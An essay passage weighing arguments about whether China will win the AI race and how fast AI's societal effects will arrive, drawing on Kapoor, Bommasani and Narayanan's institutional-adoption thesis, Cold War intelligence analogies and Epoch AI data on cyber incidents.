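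People who accept that Chinese models are behind often give other reasons for expecting China to win, and Qian examines several. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power cannot make up for missing chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. These arguments concern resources, as did the American estimates of Soviet factory output, and a benchmark cannot test them directly.

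Qian thinks the fear of China is more a psychological problem than one of capability. That seems too strong, because some of the worry is about how quickly each country puts AI to use. A country with slightly weaker models could still gain more from AI if its companies and armed forces adopted it faster.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. But their central argument is that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI risks, which they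 consider the most neglected defence.

Someone who holds this view can accept a higher test score without expecting its effects to arrive any sooner. Wohlstetter's missile figures did not change Paul Warnke's mind in the 1970s either, and Team B and the CIA still disagreed about Soviet aims when they agreed on the number of launchers. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are predicting how fast events will move, and this can be checked against later events much more easily than claims about Soviet intentions could.

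Their argument is strongest for work such as medicine or law, where regulations, habits and liability slow the adoption of any new tool. It is weaker inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research within days. It is also weaker for criminals, who do not have to wait for institutions to change. A hospital may need a year to replace an old computer system, while someone who wants to break into it can start using a new model the day it appears. Slow institutions increase the danger in that case, which is a good reason to follow the three authors' advice about resilience.

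Evidence about AI's effects is beginning to appear, but it is no easier to interpret than a test score. In October, Stewart (2026) pointed readers of *The Epoch Brief* to Epoch AI's data on whether AI's growing security abilities were affecting people's lives, under the label "cyber incidents flat since Fable 5". Fable 5, a Claude model, was generally available by the summer. A flat count could mean that criminals are slow to adopt new tools, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan might expect. It could also mean that the safeguards on American models are working, that defenders have used AI to repair flaws first, or that some victims have not yet noticed the attacks. Researchers would need records of failed and undetected attacks, as well as reported incidents, to tell these explanations apart.
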